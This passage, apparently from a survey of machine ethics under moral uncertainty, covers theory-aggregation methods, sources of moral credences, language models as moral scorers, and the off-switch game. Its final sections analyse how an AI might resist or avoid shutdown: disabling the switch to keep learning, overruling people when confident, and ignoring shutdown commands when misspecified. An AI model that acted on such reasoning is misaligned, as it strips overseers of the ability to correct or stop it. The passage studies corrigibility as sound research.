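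Some of AMULED's mistakes had nothing to do with ethics. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes correctly identified that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it would be wrong, but still sent the robot right because the milk was in that direction, even though going up would have brought the robot just as close. The larger GPT-4o did better with a similar prompt, so newer models may not make this error. Better models would not necessarily fix another limitation, which is that a single model generates the assessments for all five perspectives. If it gets the situation wrong, all five may be wrong in the same way.

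*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, with 98 gridworlds based on trolley problems. The designer writes a "morality chain", a list of norms in strict order of priority, and a formula scores the agent between 0 and 1. In one gridworld, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it flips a switch, and one dies if it pushes a bystander. If the ban on personally harming someone comes first and minimising deaths second, the norms have weights of 200 and 1. Doing nothing then scores 0.995, flipping the switch 0.997 and pushing 0.004. With the norms reversed, the scores are 0.005, 0.403 and 0.796. With the ban first, saving two lives by flipping the switch raises the score by only 0.002, so an agent can score very well while letting people die needlessly.

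In one variant that Rosen and colleagues tested, the agent can sacrifice itself. An agent trained only to complete its task scored 0.192, and one that also lost reward for violating norms scored 0.996, but an agent that moved at random scored 0.955. The standard switch problem with a utilitarian chain is more informative because the random agent scored only 0.297, compared with 0.037 for the task-only agent and 0.935 for the agent that lost reward for violations. Agents that lost reward for violations had the highest average score in every scenario reported. However, the test measures obedience to one fixed ranking, not compromise between uncertain theories, and Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force.

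Work on language models has also concentrated on following a chosen ethical framework. *MoralReason (2025)* uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason within a specified ethical tradition and apply it to new situations. It cites earlier work by Tennant and colleagues, who wrote separate utilitarian and deontological reward functions for models playing strategic games. An agent that could apply each theory reliably would be useful in a morally uncertain machine, but the machine would still need a rule for combining the theories.

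### What each method asks of the designer

| Method | What the designer must supply | How conflicts end |
|---|---|---|
| Nash voting | A score function and a credence for each theory, and the length of an episode | The networks compete with limited budgets |
| Variance voting | A score function and a credence for each theory, the list of actions, and a representative range of situations | The agent adds up normalised values |
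| Hypothetical retrospection | Branches with probabilities, moral principles and, where needed, classes of utility | The agent picks the action it can most probably defend |
| AMULED | Descriptions of the moral perspectives, a language model, and a limit on how far the agent may stray from its task | The program favours perspectives that agree |
| Morality chain | A strict order of norms | The higher norm wins |

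*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that choosing a procedure for combining moral views is itself a moral decision. The gridworld results support this, since the double trolley agent, with the same theories and credences, diverts the trolley under variance voting but refuses to under Nash voting. Less visible choices, such as the range of X in training, can change the result as much as the credences do.

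A designer can change the credences of Ecoffet and Lehman's agents without retraining them, because the agents' networks take credences as an input and train on many different splits. The agents don't revise their credences from experience, and Ecoffet and Lehman leave the question of how a machine could revise its own to future research.

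## Where the credences come from

Possible sources for a morally uncertain machine's credences include the designer's own judgement, opinion surveys, records of people's choices and, more recently, language models. Whether a source is suitable depends on what "credence" means, and researchers use the word in two senses. Ecoffet and Lehman use it for the degree of belief in a theory, while others use it for the share of people who hold the theory.

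### Degree of belief and share of the population

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, switch openly from the first sense to the second, replacing the credence in a theory with the share of the population that adheres to it, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen person does. They consider this consistent with the original definition because shares, like probabilities, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Accounting for Context*, by Szabo and Modgil, also treats credences as a proxy for shares, though according to a footnote, they can represent one person's confidence.

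The share of people who hold a theory can differ widely from their credence in it. Suppose each of the 100 residents of a mining town has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in strict deontology. If a survey asks which theory they hold, all 100 will name utilitarianism, so its share is 1. A robot that used this share as its credence would ignore deontology, although every resident has serious doubts about utilitarianism. In a second town, 60 residents are certain of utilitarianism and 40 are certain of deontology. Nobody there is morally uncertain, but the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as each resident's credences in the first town.

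A designer can treat the share of survey respondents who favour each theory as evidence about which theory is correct, but the resulting credence depends heavily on how well the designer assumes people recognise a correct theory. Suppose that exactly one of the two theories is correct, that the designer starts with equal credence in each, and that each respondent independently picks the correct one with probability r. If 60 respondents pick utilitarianism and 40 pick the other theory, the odds on utilitarianism are multiplied by (r / (1 − r))²⁰. If r is 0.5, respondents are guessing and the credence in utilitarianism stays at 0.5. If r is 0.51, it rises to 0.69, and if r is 0.6, it exceeds 0.999.

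The two kinds of credence also change for different reasons. If a survey of another 100 people gives the same split, the share of utilitarians stays at 0.6, but with r at 0.51 the degree of belief in utilitarianism rises from 0.69 to 0.83. If 50 deontologists move to the second town, the share of utilitarians falls from 0.6 to 0.4, though nobody has changed their mind. A sound new argument against deontology should lower a designer's degree of belief in deontology once the designer understands it, but it affects the share only when other people accept it.

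Shares make more sense as a way to divide influence. A deontologist minority then gets 40% of the weight because its members have a claim to be heard, regardless of how likely they are to be right. Using shares this way is a compromise between people, and a machine's designer could choose it even if certain which theory was true.

### From opinions to numbers

The simplest source is the designer's judgement, as in the mine robot's credences of 0.6 and 0.4. This fits the belief reading, since the designer can weigh arguments as well as opinions, but the credences reflect only one person's view.

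Surveys draw on more people. The survey in which philosophers divided roughly evenly between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics provides shares directly, but only for philosophers. Most people have never chosen a moral theory, so large studies ask them about cases instead. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world (1.3 million, according to Martinho and colleagues) decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers cannot infer each theory's share from these answers, because someone who spares five pedestrians rather than one could be a utilitarian or a deontologist who permits redirecting a threat.

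Researchers therefore need a step between collecting answers and combining them. *Accounting for Context* sets out a simplified version of a pipeline that Noothigattu and colleagues published in 2019:

1. *Elicit.* People say what they would do, or what a machine should do, in simulated moral dilemmas.
2. *Infer.* A program works out a reward or utility function for each person from those answers, usually by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from conduct.
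3. *Aggregate.* A rule combines these functions into one, which the machine adopts.

A machine that uses a separate function for every member of society may be too slow for decisions that must be made in a fraction of a second. Averaging everyone into one profile is faster but can hide the views of minorities. Martinho and colleagues looked for an approach between these two.

### Moral classes among Dutch commuters

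Their tool is a latent class choice model, which economists use to find groups, or classes, of people with similar preferences. "Latent" means nobody assigns people to the classes in advance. The program estimates the size and preferences of each class together, searching for the combination that makes the observed choices most probable.

The data came from a 2017 experiment with 99 people in the Netherlands who regularly commuted by car. Each person supported or opposed each of 16 transport schemes, which gave 1,584 choices. Each scheme would raise or lower each of four things: car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious traffic injuries by 100 a year, and traffic deaths by five a year. The 16 schemes covered every combination of increases and decreases.

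Within a class, a scheme's utility is a weighted sum of these four consequences plus a constant. The classes' utilities then combine as in MEC, with the classes' shares in place of credences. Martinho and colleagues treat each class's set of weights as a moral theory but do not match the classes to utilitarianism or any other named view.

They found three classes, which they named after their main concerns. Dividing one weight by another gives the rise in annual car tax that each class would consider as bad as another harm:

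| Class | Share | Five more deaths a year | 100 more serious injuries a year | 20 more minutes of travel per working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | €66 | €24 | €14 |
| Want-it-alls | 65% | €437 | €596 | €102 |
| Efficient | 22% | €106 | €219 | €506 |

For the financially driven class, only the weight on tax is statistically significant, so its other figures could well be zero.

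For example, suppose one scheme lowers tax and travel time but increases injuries and deaths, and another does the reverse. The safer scheme is 3.82 points worse for the financially driven class, 4.07 better for the want-it-alls and 3.27 worse for the efficient class. Weighted by the class shares, its advantage is −0.53 + 2.65 − 0.72 = 1.40, allowing for rounding, so the machine chooses it.

Martinho and colleagues compared two imaginary AI systems that choose policies for a society. The "morally uncertain" system used the three classes, and the "morally certain" one used a single set of weights estimated from everyone's choices. Both ranked the 16 schemes in the same order. They then generated 5,000 random pairs of policies with intermediate consequences, and the systems chose differently in 85 of them (1.7%). In two of the three disagreements they describe in detail, the certain system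 chose a policy that saved time but led to more deaths, and the uncertain system chose a safer one.

This is weak evidence that moral uncertainty matters. Each class's utility is a weighted sum of the same four consequences, so the average over the classes is too. The three-class system therefore acts exactly like one that is certain of a single theory with the averaged weights. The published utilities imply that deaths make up about 25% of the total weight in the three-class system and 23% in the other, while travel time makes up 14% and 15%. Such similar weights can produce different choices only when two policies are nearly tied. Martinho and colleagues generally favour the uncertain system, but they say there is no clear-cut answer as to which should prevail when the two systems disagree.

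Two technical choices also affect who has influence. The standard statistical test favoured at least four classes, but the researchers kept three because they thought four would be too many to interpret. They defend using few classes as the simplest adequate explanation of the data. That is a good statistical reason, but a minority too small to improve a model's fit may still hold a moral view that deserves weight.

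The other choice concerns the common scale. The model measures utility relative to the randomness in people's answers, and it assumes the same amount of randomness in every class. If the efficient class had answered more erratically, its estimated weights would have been smaller. If they had been half as large, the class would have counted for half as much in the comparison above, even with the same share of the population. The model therefore sets the comparison between moral theories by how consistently people answer questions, which has no obvious connection to how much is morally at stake.

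The financially driven class's 14% credence may be a fair weight for people who want lower car taxes if it is read as a share. But hardly anyone would accept it as a degree of belief, because it would then mean a 14% chance that car tax is nearly all that matters morally in transport policy. The commuters were answering questions about a tax and a journey that were partly their own, so their answers probably mix moral views with self-interest.

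### Adjusting credences to the situation

People who answer surveys about simulated dilemmas usually know exactly what each action would do. Szabo and Modgil argue that credences from such surveys may not suit a machine that has to predict the consequences itself. As an example, they move the firefighting robot's choice between two rooms to a hospital in a country under military blockade. The left room holds insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade continues. The right room holds an unconscious patient who will die without help.

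A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but it depends on the robot's forecast that the blockade will last, which a small computer in a hurry may get wrong. A deontological rule to help people in immediate danger favours the patient and requires no forecast. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism for the left room only. Their main formula is

c_x(t) = α × g(x, t) × c(t)

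Here c(t) is the original credence in theory t, and g(x, t) is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how well the theory can assess action x in this situation. The constant α makes the new credences for each action add up to 1. If several features of the situation matter, the formula multiplies their numbers.

The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the left room, g is 0.1 for utilitarianism and 1 for deontology. Multiplying each credence by g gives 0.06 and 0.4, and dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives new credences of about 0.13 and 0.87. Both theories are reliable for the right room, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious formula replaces the product of g(x, t) and the credence c(t) with the smaller of the two. For the left room, this gives 0.2 and 0.8 after dividing by the sum.

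Szabo and Modgil suppose that the left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room scores 0 and 3. The adjustment lowers the left room's overall score from 0.6 to about 0.13 and leaves the right room's at 1.2, so the right room is chosen either way.

They apply the same idea to other features of a situation. A rule against vehicles in a park is a poor guide when an ambulance has to reach an injured person, so a machine should have less credence in rule-based theories when it faces situations their rules were not written for. Survey answers can also depend on which options the simulation offered. Respondents might say that a car in a tunnel must swerve into the wall, killing its passenger, to spare three pedestrians. If a real car could instead scrape along the wall, risking injury to the passenger and serious injury to one pedestrian, the sacrifice might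 no longer be required.

### When every theory favours the room that loses

Credences that vary between actions can produce a surprising result, as in a second version of the hospital case. Here the robot has even less computing power, and both its theories are utilitarian. Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each action, while two-level utilitarianism follows good general rules and calculates only where no rule applies. One of these rules is to save lives wherever possible, which applies to the patient but not to the insulin.

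The robot's calculations are now unreliable for both rooms, so g is 0.1 wherever a theory requires the robot to calculate. It is 1 only for two-level utilitarianism in the right room, where the theory provides a rule. The original credences are again 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
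| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, yet the robot goes right, which violates the weak Pareto principle. Szabo and Modgil prove that any method with two features can produce such violations. First, the adjustment can turn the original credences into any others, given a suitable situation. Second, whenever some theory scores action a higher than the same or another theory scores action b, the rule for combining theories ranks a above b under some credences. Both of their adjustment formulas have the first feature, and MEC has the second.

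They regard the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, not a fault. In the best-known example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher proportion of men than women overall, although its departments admitted women at higher rates, because more women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the hospital case, the theories correspond to departments, the scores to admission rates and the credences to the proportions of applicants. The right room wins because most of its weight falls on two-level utilitarianism, which gives high scores to both rooms.

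The arithmetic is the same, but the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Berkeley's overall admission rates were misleading about whether departments favoured men, because they also reflected where people had applied. The remedy was to compare men and women within each department. Here, that means comparing the rooms within each theory, and the left room wins both comparisons by one point. If the credences were the same for both rooms, the left room would also win overall by one point, whatever the credences were. The robot's choice of room does not affect which theory is correct, so it is hard to see why the credences should depend on the room.

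Another test is to change a theory's zero point, which never affects the decision when credences are fixed. But here, subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores leaves 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The totals become 1 and 0, so the robot now goes left. A utility function has no natural zero, unlike an admission rate, which is zero when a department admits nobody. Szabo and Modgil could reply that their scores measure an action's overall goodness and so have a meaningful zero, but they would then have to explain how to find it.

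The adjustment also fails to serve its purpose. The forecast about the blockade is unreliable, which should count against the left room. But both theories depend on that forecast, so their values of g are equally low and the constant α cancels them out. The left room's total stays at 2.2, while the right room's total rises from 1.2 to 2.61.

These points suggest that the violation is a defect. A robot that doubts its forecast can include that doubt in the scores. Suppose act utilitarianism scores the left room 1 if the blockade continues and −1 if it soon ends, because the patient would then have died for nothing. If the blockade has a 0.4 chance of continuing, the expected score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, which is below the right room's 0, so the theory itself now favours the patient. Baum and Slavkovik generalise this with a formula that assigns one probability to each combination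 of factual context and moral view. Because these probabilities are the same for every action, an option that is better on every view in every context always has the higher expected score.

If credences are shares of people, the adjustment also has a political drawback. In the first hospital case, utilitarians make up 60% of the population but have 13% of the influence over the left room because the robot's computer is slow, and nobody asked them whether they would accept this. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences in these ways or that machines should. They suggest that future systems could discuss reasons with a person to learn how that person's priorities vary. For example, a travel assistant might remind a user that she usually chooses good-value hotels, and learn from her reply that the trip's carbon footprint matters more to her this time because she will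 spend little time indoors.

### Language models as a source of moral scores

Language models can assess thousands of dilemmas at little cost. They could supply each theory's scores for actions, or the weights assigned to the theories.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, tried to obtain the scores using 42,501 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Several language models rated how acceptable the conduct was, from 0 to 1, under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. A program then merged the ratings into one probability of acceptability for each theory and dilemma, giving more weight to models it estimated to be more reliable.

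When the researchers added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, a plain average followed it more closely than it followed any real model, while their method gave the fake model little influence. They also adjusted how the model Llama2-13B represented the words for deontology, which raised its agreement with the consensus from 37.7 to 59.0 on a 100-point measure. When all the models were variants of Llama, they agreed too little for a clear consensus, and the same kind of adjustment made the weakest model agree less.

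The method estimates a model's reliability from how closely its ratings match the consensus, so it counts an error that most models share as a sign of reliability. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for "coherence over correctness", and that without a ground truth it is an open question what would make one consensus better than another. Their scores would still need weights before a machine could combine the theories.

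It is difficult to infer credences in moral theories from a language model's reasoning. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 640 versions of the trolley problem and classified the reasons they gave. When a model reasoned before deciding, its reasons were mostly deontological, such as protecting the vulnerable. When it decided first and then explained itself, they were mostly consequentialist, such as saving more lives. A designer who used these proportions as credences would therefore build a machine with different credences depending on whether the model was asked to reason before or after deciding.

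The verdicts also depend on how a dilemma is presented. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share that changed when the models were given identical text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. The format of the question had the largest effect. Two formats that differed in whether the verdict or the explanation came first, or in where the instructions were placed, produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

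One obvious remedy, asking many times and averaging the answers, can create an order that the individual answers lack. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations, such as disloyalty and physical harm, was worse. They gave each model six sets of violations at different levels of severity, each in two orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices. They then tested whether the choices were transitive, as a utility function requires.

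In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking if the model had to favour the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. When the threshold was raised to nine times out of ten, 8 sets fitted. Only 13 fitted a mixture of several rankings, the pattern expected from an agent that draws on different moral views in fixed proportions. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

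When each model's answers were averaged, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. These rankings were nearly the same across models and resembled those of typical human participants, but they matched none of the individual sets of answers. For example, suppose that in one set a model judges A worse than B with probability 0.9, B worse than C with probability 0.9, and A worse than C with probability 0.3. In another set the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Each set contains a cycle, but the averages are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.6, which rank A worst, then B, then C. Wasson and colleagues ran the models without a reasoning stage and read their preferences from the first word of the answer, so models that reason first might do better.

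Training can make a model more consistent, but that does not make its judgements better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small version of the language model Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote arguments about each case from five ethical perspectives, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it rated stronger.

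| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model's answers steadier and more direct, but the model became no better at resisting a one-sided account and slightly worse at understanding fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reason from whatever premises the user supplies. They ran each version of the training once, on only one size of model, so larger models may respond differently. Even so, a designer cannot take stable answers as a sign that a model's moral scores are sound.

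### Whether aggregated opinion can justify a decision

Even if a designer knew exactly what share of people held each moral view, it would not follow that a machine ought to act on those shares, because the popularity of a moral view does not make it correct. Defenders of aggregation can answer that they are looking for a fair procedure, not the moral truth. When nobody can show which theory is right, giving each person's view some weight may be easier to defend than imposing the designer's own.

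Baum and Slavkovik object that this only moves the moral decisions elsewhere. Someone has to decide whose opinions count, how to measure them and which rule combines them, and each decision needs an ethical justification that the opinions cannot provide. In the commuter experiment, for example, all 99 respondents drove to work, but the policies would also affect cyclists and pedestrians, who can die in traffic without benefiting from lower car taxes. Including them might have changed the classes and their shares, and the statistical model cannot determine whether they belonged in the sample.

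It may also be wrong to aggregate at all. Baum and Slavkovik draw on Amartya Sen's condition of liberalism, which leaves some matters to individuals. A person who considers nudity wrong may want their own phone to block nude images, and following the average opinion of all users instead would violate their autonomy. In shared systems, some people may have a special role, as a doctor does in decisions about which patients to treat first. Baum and Slavkovik do not reject aggregation, but they want designers to state their assumptions openly and allow people to challenge them. The designer of the mine robot could survey the miners, their families or the general public, and would have to justify that choice before collecting any answers.

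## The value of moral information and deference to people

A value learner can improve its starting credences by asking people questions or watching what they do. It has reason to do this because better credences lead to better choices. Some AI researchers argue that the same reason would lead a morally uncertain machine to let people overrule it or switch it off.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner that Hosiasson published in 1931.

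The mine robot shows how the theorem works. On the shared scale assumed earlier, bringing down the roof scores −1 under utilitarianism and −5 under deontology, and doing nothing scores −5 and 0. The robot's credences are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose an adviser could tell it for certain which theory is correct:

Choosing now: the better of −2.6 and −3.0, which is −2.6

Asking first: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6

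The answer is worth two points. If the adviser were right only 80% of the time, asking first would score −1.48, so the answer would be worth 1.12 points. At 54%, the answer would be worth nothing, because the robot would bring down the roof whatever the adviser said.

The general proof compares two expressions, in which A_j stands for the available actions and E_k for the possible answers:

EU(choose now) = max_j Σ_k P(E_k) × EU(A_j | E_k)

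EU(learn first) = Σ_k P(E_k) × max_j EU(A_j | E_k)

An agent that learns the answer to a moral question before acting can pick the best action for that answer, rather than one action to cover every possible answer. It can also always take the action it would have chosen without learning the answer.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases that break the theorem's conditions. Someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography has good reason not to read a plot summary first, because knowing the villain would spoil the novel. A moral example might be a gift that means less if the giver first checked whether it was owed. The proof also assumes that the agent will later update its beliefs correctly and maximise the same expected utility. The agent that looked only three steps ahead did not meet this condition.

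A mixture utility is an ordinary utility function, so the theorem covers questions about which candidate function is correct as well as questions about rock and water. This holds provided that some observation could help answer them, but no observation could help with Yudkowsky's sealed coin.

### Refining a value

Good's theorem assumes that the agent can already put a value on every outcome it might learn about. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for an agent that has not yet worked out its values in detail. They use a form of decision theory in which actions, states and outcomes are all propositions, and any proposition divides into more specific ones. To refine an action, the agent divides it into versions it had not considered and values each version separately. The theorem rests on two main assumptions:

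- *Refinement reflection.* The value the agent now gives an action equals the value it expects, on average, to give that action after refining it.
- *Refinement uncertainty.* The agent does not know how the refinement will turn out, and its uncertainty is spread continuously over the possible results. The chance that two versions turn out exactly equal in value is therefore zero.

Let V₀ be the value of the agent's best action before refinement, V′ the value of its best alternative to that action, and u₁ and u₂ the values of the two versions it discovers. If refinement costs nothing, then

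E[ max(V′, u₁, u₂) ] > V₀

Suppose an action is worth 5 and turns out to have two equally weighted versions, one worth 8 and one worth 2. The average is still 5, but the agent can now choose the version worth 8. In other cases, both versions might turn out to be worth less than 5, and the agent could then switch to its best alternative. London and Mohseni compare an unrefined action to a bundle that someone buys without knowing its contents.

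When each refinement step reduces utility, the agent should continue as long as the next step's expected gain exceeds that loss. With expected gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and a loss of 1 per step, it should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 2.5.

Their main example is a rare orange that an arborist and a baker find together. At first, each thinks only of dividing it or fighting for it, and finds both options equally good. On reflection, the arborist realises she wants the seeds in the fruit, and the baker realises he wants the rind for pastries. To add some numbers, suppose each values the part they want at 8 and the other part at 2. Half of each part is then worth 5 in total to either person, as is an even chance of winning the whole orange. If the arborist takes the fruit and the baker takes the rind, each gets 8, while the opposite division would give each 2.

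Learning a fact changes the probabilities of possibilities that the agent has already described and valued, whereas refining a value means drawing new distinctions and deciding how much they matter. The two can be hard to separate. For example, one could say that the arborist always valued seeds and merely noticed a new way to divide an orange. Much of the guaranteed gain from refinement comes from having more options. If the agent could not control which version of an action occurred, refinement would help only when the new valuation led it to choose a different action, much as information does in Good's theorem.

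Refinement can sometimes remove the need for an exchange rate between values. London and Mohseni show that when one value favours an action and another opposes it, there may be some chance that refinement reveals a version of the action that is best by both values. If the mine robot found that it could collapse the upper tunnel beyond the injured miner and still stop the water, utilitarians and deontologists would agree on that action. The theorem does not establish how often such options exist.

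The value learners that Dewey and Armstrong described do not refine their values in this sense, because every function in their pool already scores every world. The reflection assumption also excludes some badly designed machines, such as Soares's machine with the animatronic figures, which expects its values to change in a known direction. The theorem therefore gives that machine no reason to keep learning.

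### The off-switch game

If information about values is worth having, a machine might have reason to accept correction as a source of it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) test this idea with a model of one robot and one person. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a utility of 0, whether the robot or the person does it.

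A rational person who knows her own preferences will stop the robot exactly when the action would be bad for her. The robot therefore loses nothing by letting her decide, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is Good's theorem again, with her decision as the free information. Lightning might also disable the robot, but it carries no information about whether the action is good for her, so the robot has no reason to risk a storm.

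People also make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability q in either case. Then

Acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Deferring: 10p(1 − q) − 10(1 − p)q = 10p − 10q

If p is above 0.5, acting beats switching off, and deferring is best only if q is below 1 − p.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Value of deferring if the person errs 5% of the time | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
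|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

A robot that is 60% confident will defer to a person who is wrong more than a third of the time, but a robot that is 99% confident will overrule a person who is right 95% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

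Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the person's chance of approving the action rises with its value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. The second is the value that would be lost if overrides were random. In their example, the second term is larger for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, so the car should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

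A designer could make the robot more deferential by making it less confident than the evidence warrants. In the table's last row, a robot programmed to treat 0.99 as 0.6 would defer to the person who errs 5% of the time, losing an average of 0.4 points by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, so an underconfident robot may be safe but of little use.

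*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

### Fully updated deference

In the table, the robot's tolerance for human error shrinks as its confidence grows. A machine that learns well will therefore stop deferring at some point. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* bases an objection on this. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from Yudkowsky's organisation to the Berkeley research group of Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game.

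The argument starts from a case that seems to favour deference. An AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and has begun to pursue the first when it sees its programmers approach the off switch. It concludes that the first function is wrong and gives the other two a credence of 0.5 each. Suppose the best compromise between them scores 4 on each. If the AI allows the shutdown, people will pursue their own goals and score 6 on the correct function. On these assumptions, the AI should let them switch it off.

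But the AI could also prevent the shutdown, keep studying people until it knows more, and then act on what it has learned. Suppose it would score 10 if it settled on the correct function and 0 if it settled on the wrong one. It then prefers to resist whenever it expects to identify the correct function with a probability above 0.6. It can work this out before it has learned anything, so the prospect of learning more gives it a reason to resist now.

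Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They note that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information and only then decide whether to act.

One might try to repair the scheme by making the AI believe that it cannot learn the correct function by observation. Arbital argues that this removes the reason to defer. The AI defers because it thinks people's behaviour tracks the correct function, so it must also think it can learn the function by watching them. If their behaviour does not track the function, the AI can learn nothing about it from them. Once the AI has learned all it can, any remaining uncertainty has no more effect than the sealed coin.

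The objection matters because the AI's final values may be wrong. If they were right, its resistance would do little harm. But if the pool of functions and the rule for moral evidence lead to the wrong values, the AI will eventually behave like a machine that had those values from the start, and it will also resist attempts to correct the pool or the rule.

### When the machine's model is wrong

Even an uncertain machine can be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a game in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which value is correct and tells the machine what to do. But in 10% of cases a programmer has reversed a sign, so the machine thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

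The faulty machine is uncertain about the person's preferences, as the theory recommends. But it rates the risky action higher under both possibilities, so no instruction changes its choice. It causes a loss of 50 points in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. The other 95% can add at most 1.45, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates no benefit from obeying a command to shut down.

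The result changes if programmers hard-wire the machine to obey that command. The person can then order the safe action and shut down any machine that ignores the order, which gives an average of 0.9. This works only while the machine cannot avoid situations where the person can give the command. A large reward for shutting down achieves nothing, because it makes even a sound machine shut down. Compensating the machine for what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch brings a small gain, such as spare parts.

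Carey points out that the theorems about deference assume a correct prior and a correct form for the reward function. An off switch is meant for cases where such assumptions fail, so it should not depend on them. The robot in the table above has the same problem, because it relies on its own estimate of p. If it wrongly believes that p is 0.99 when the evidence supports 0.6, it overrules the person who errs 5% of the time and averages 2 points instead of 5.5. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of this kind shuts down whenever an attentive person would want it to, but only under four conditions, one of which is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

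### People and machines that see different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a perfectly rational person and a machine that shares her goals. In their example, a machine has code that may delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine knows which kind of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

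| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, a rational person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The machine and the person both do better if the machine runs legacy code, which is half of all cases, without asking and asks only about modern code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

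If either the person or the machine knows everything the other knows, that one can safely make the decision alone. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information can make the machine defer to her less. In a variant with three system versions, the machine always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the machine to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the machine send a short message before it acts can also reduce how often it asks.

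In these examples, less deference benefits the person because the machine shares her goals. Someone who doubted that would want the machine to ask anyway, and would have to accept a lower payoff for the assurance.

### Broader priors and binding instructions

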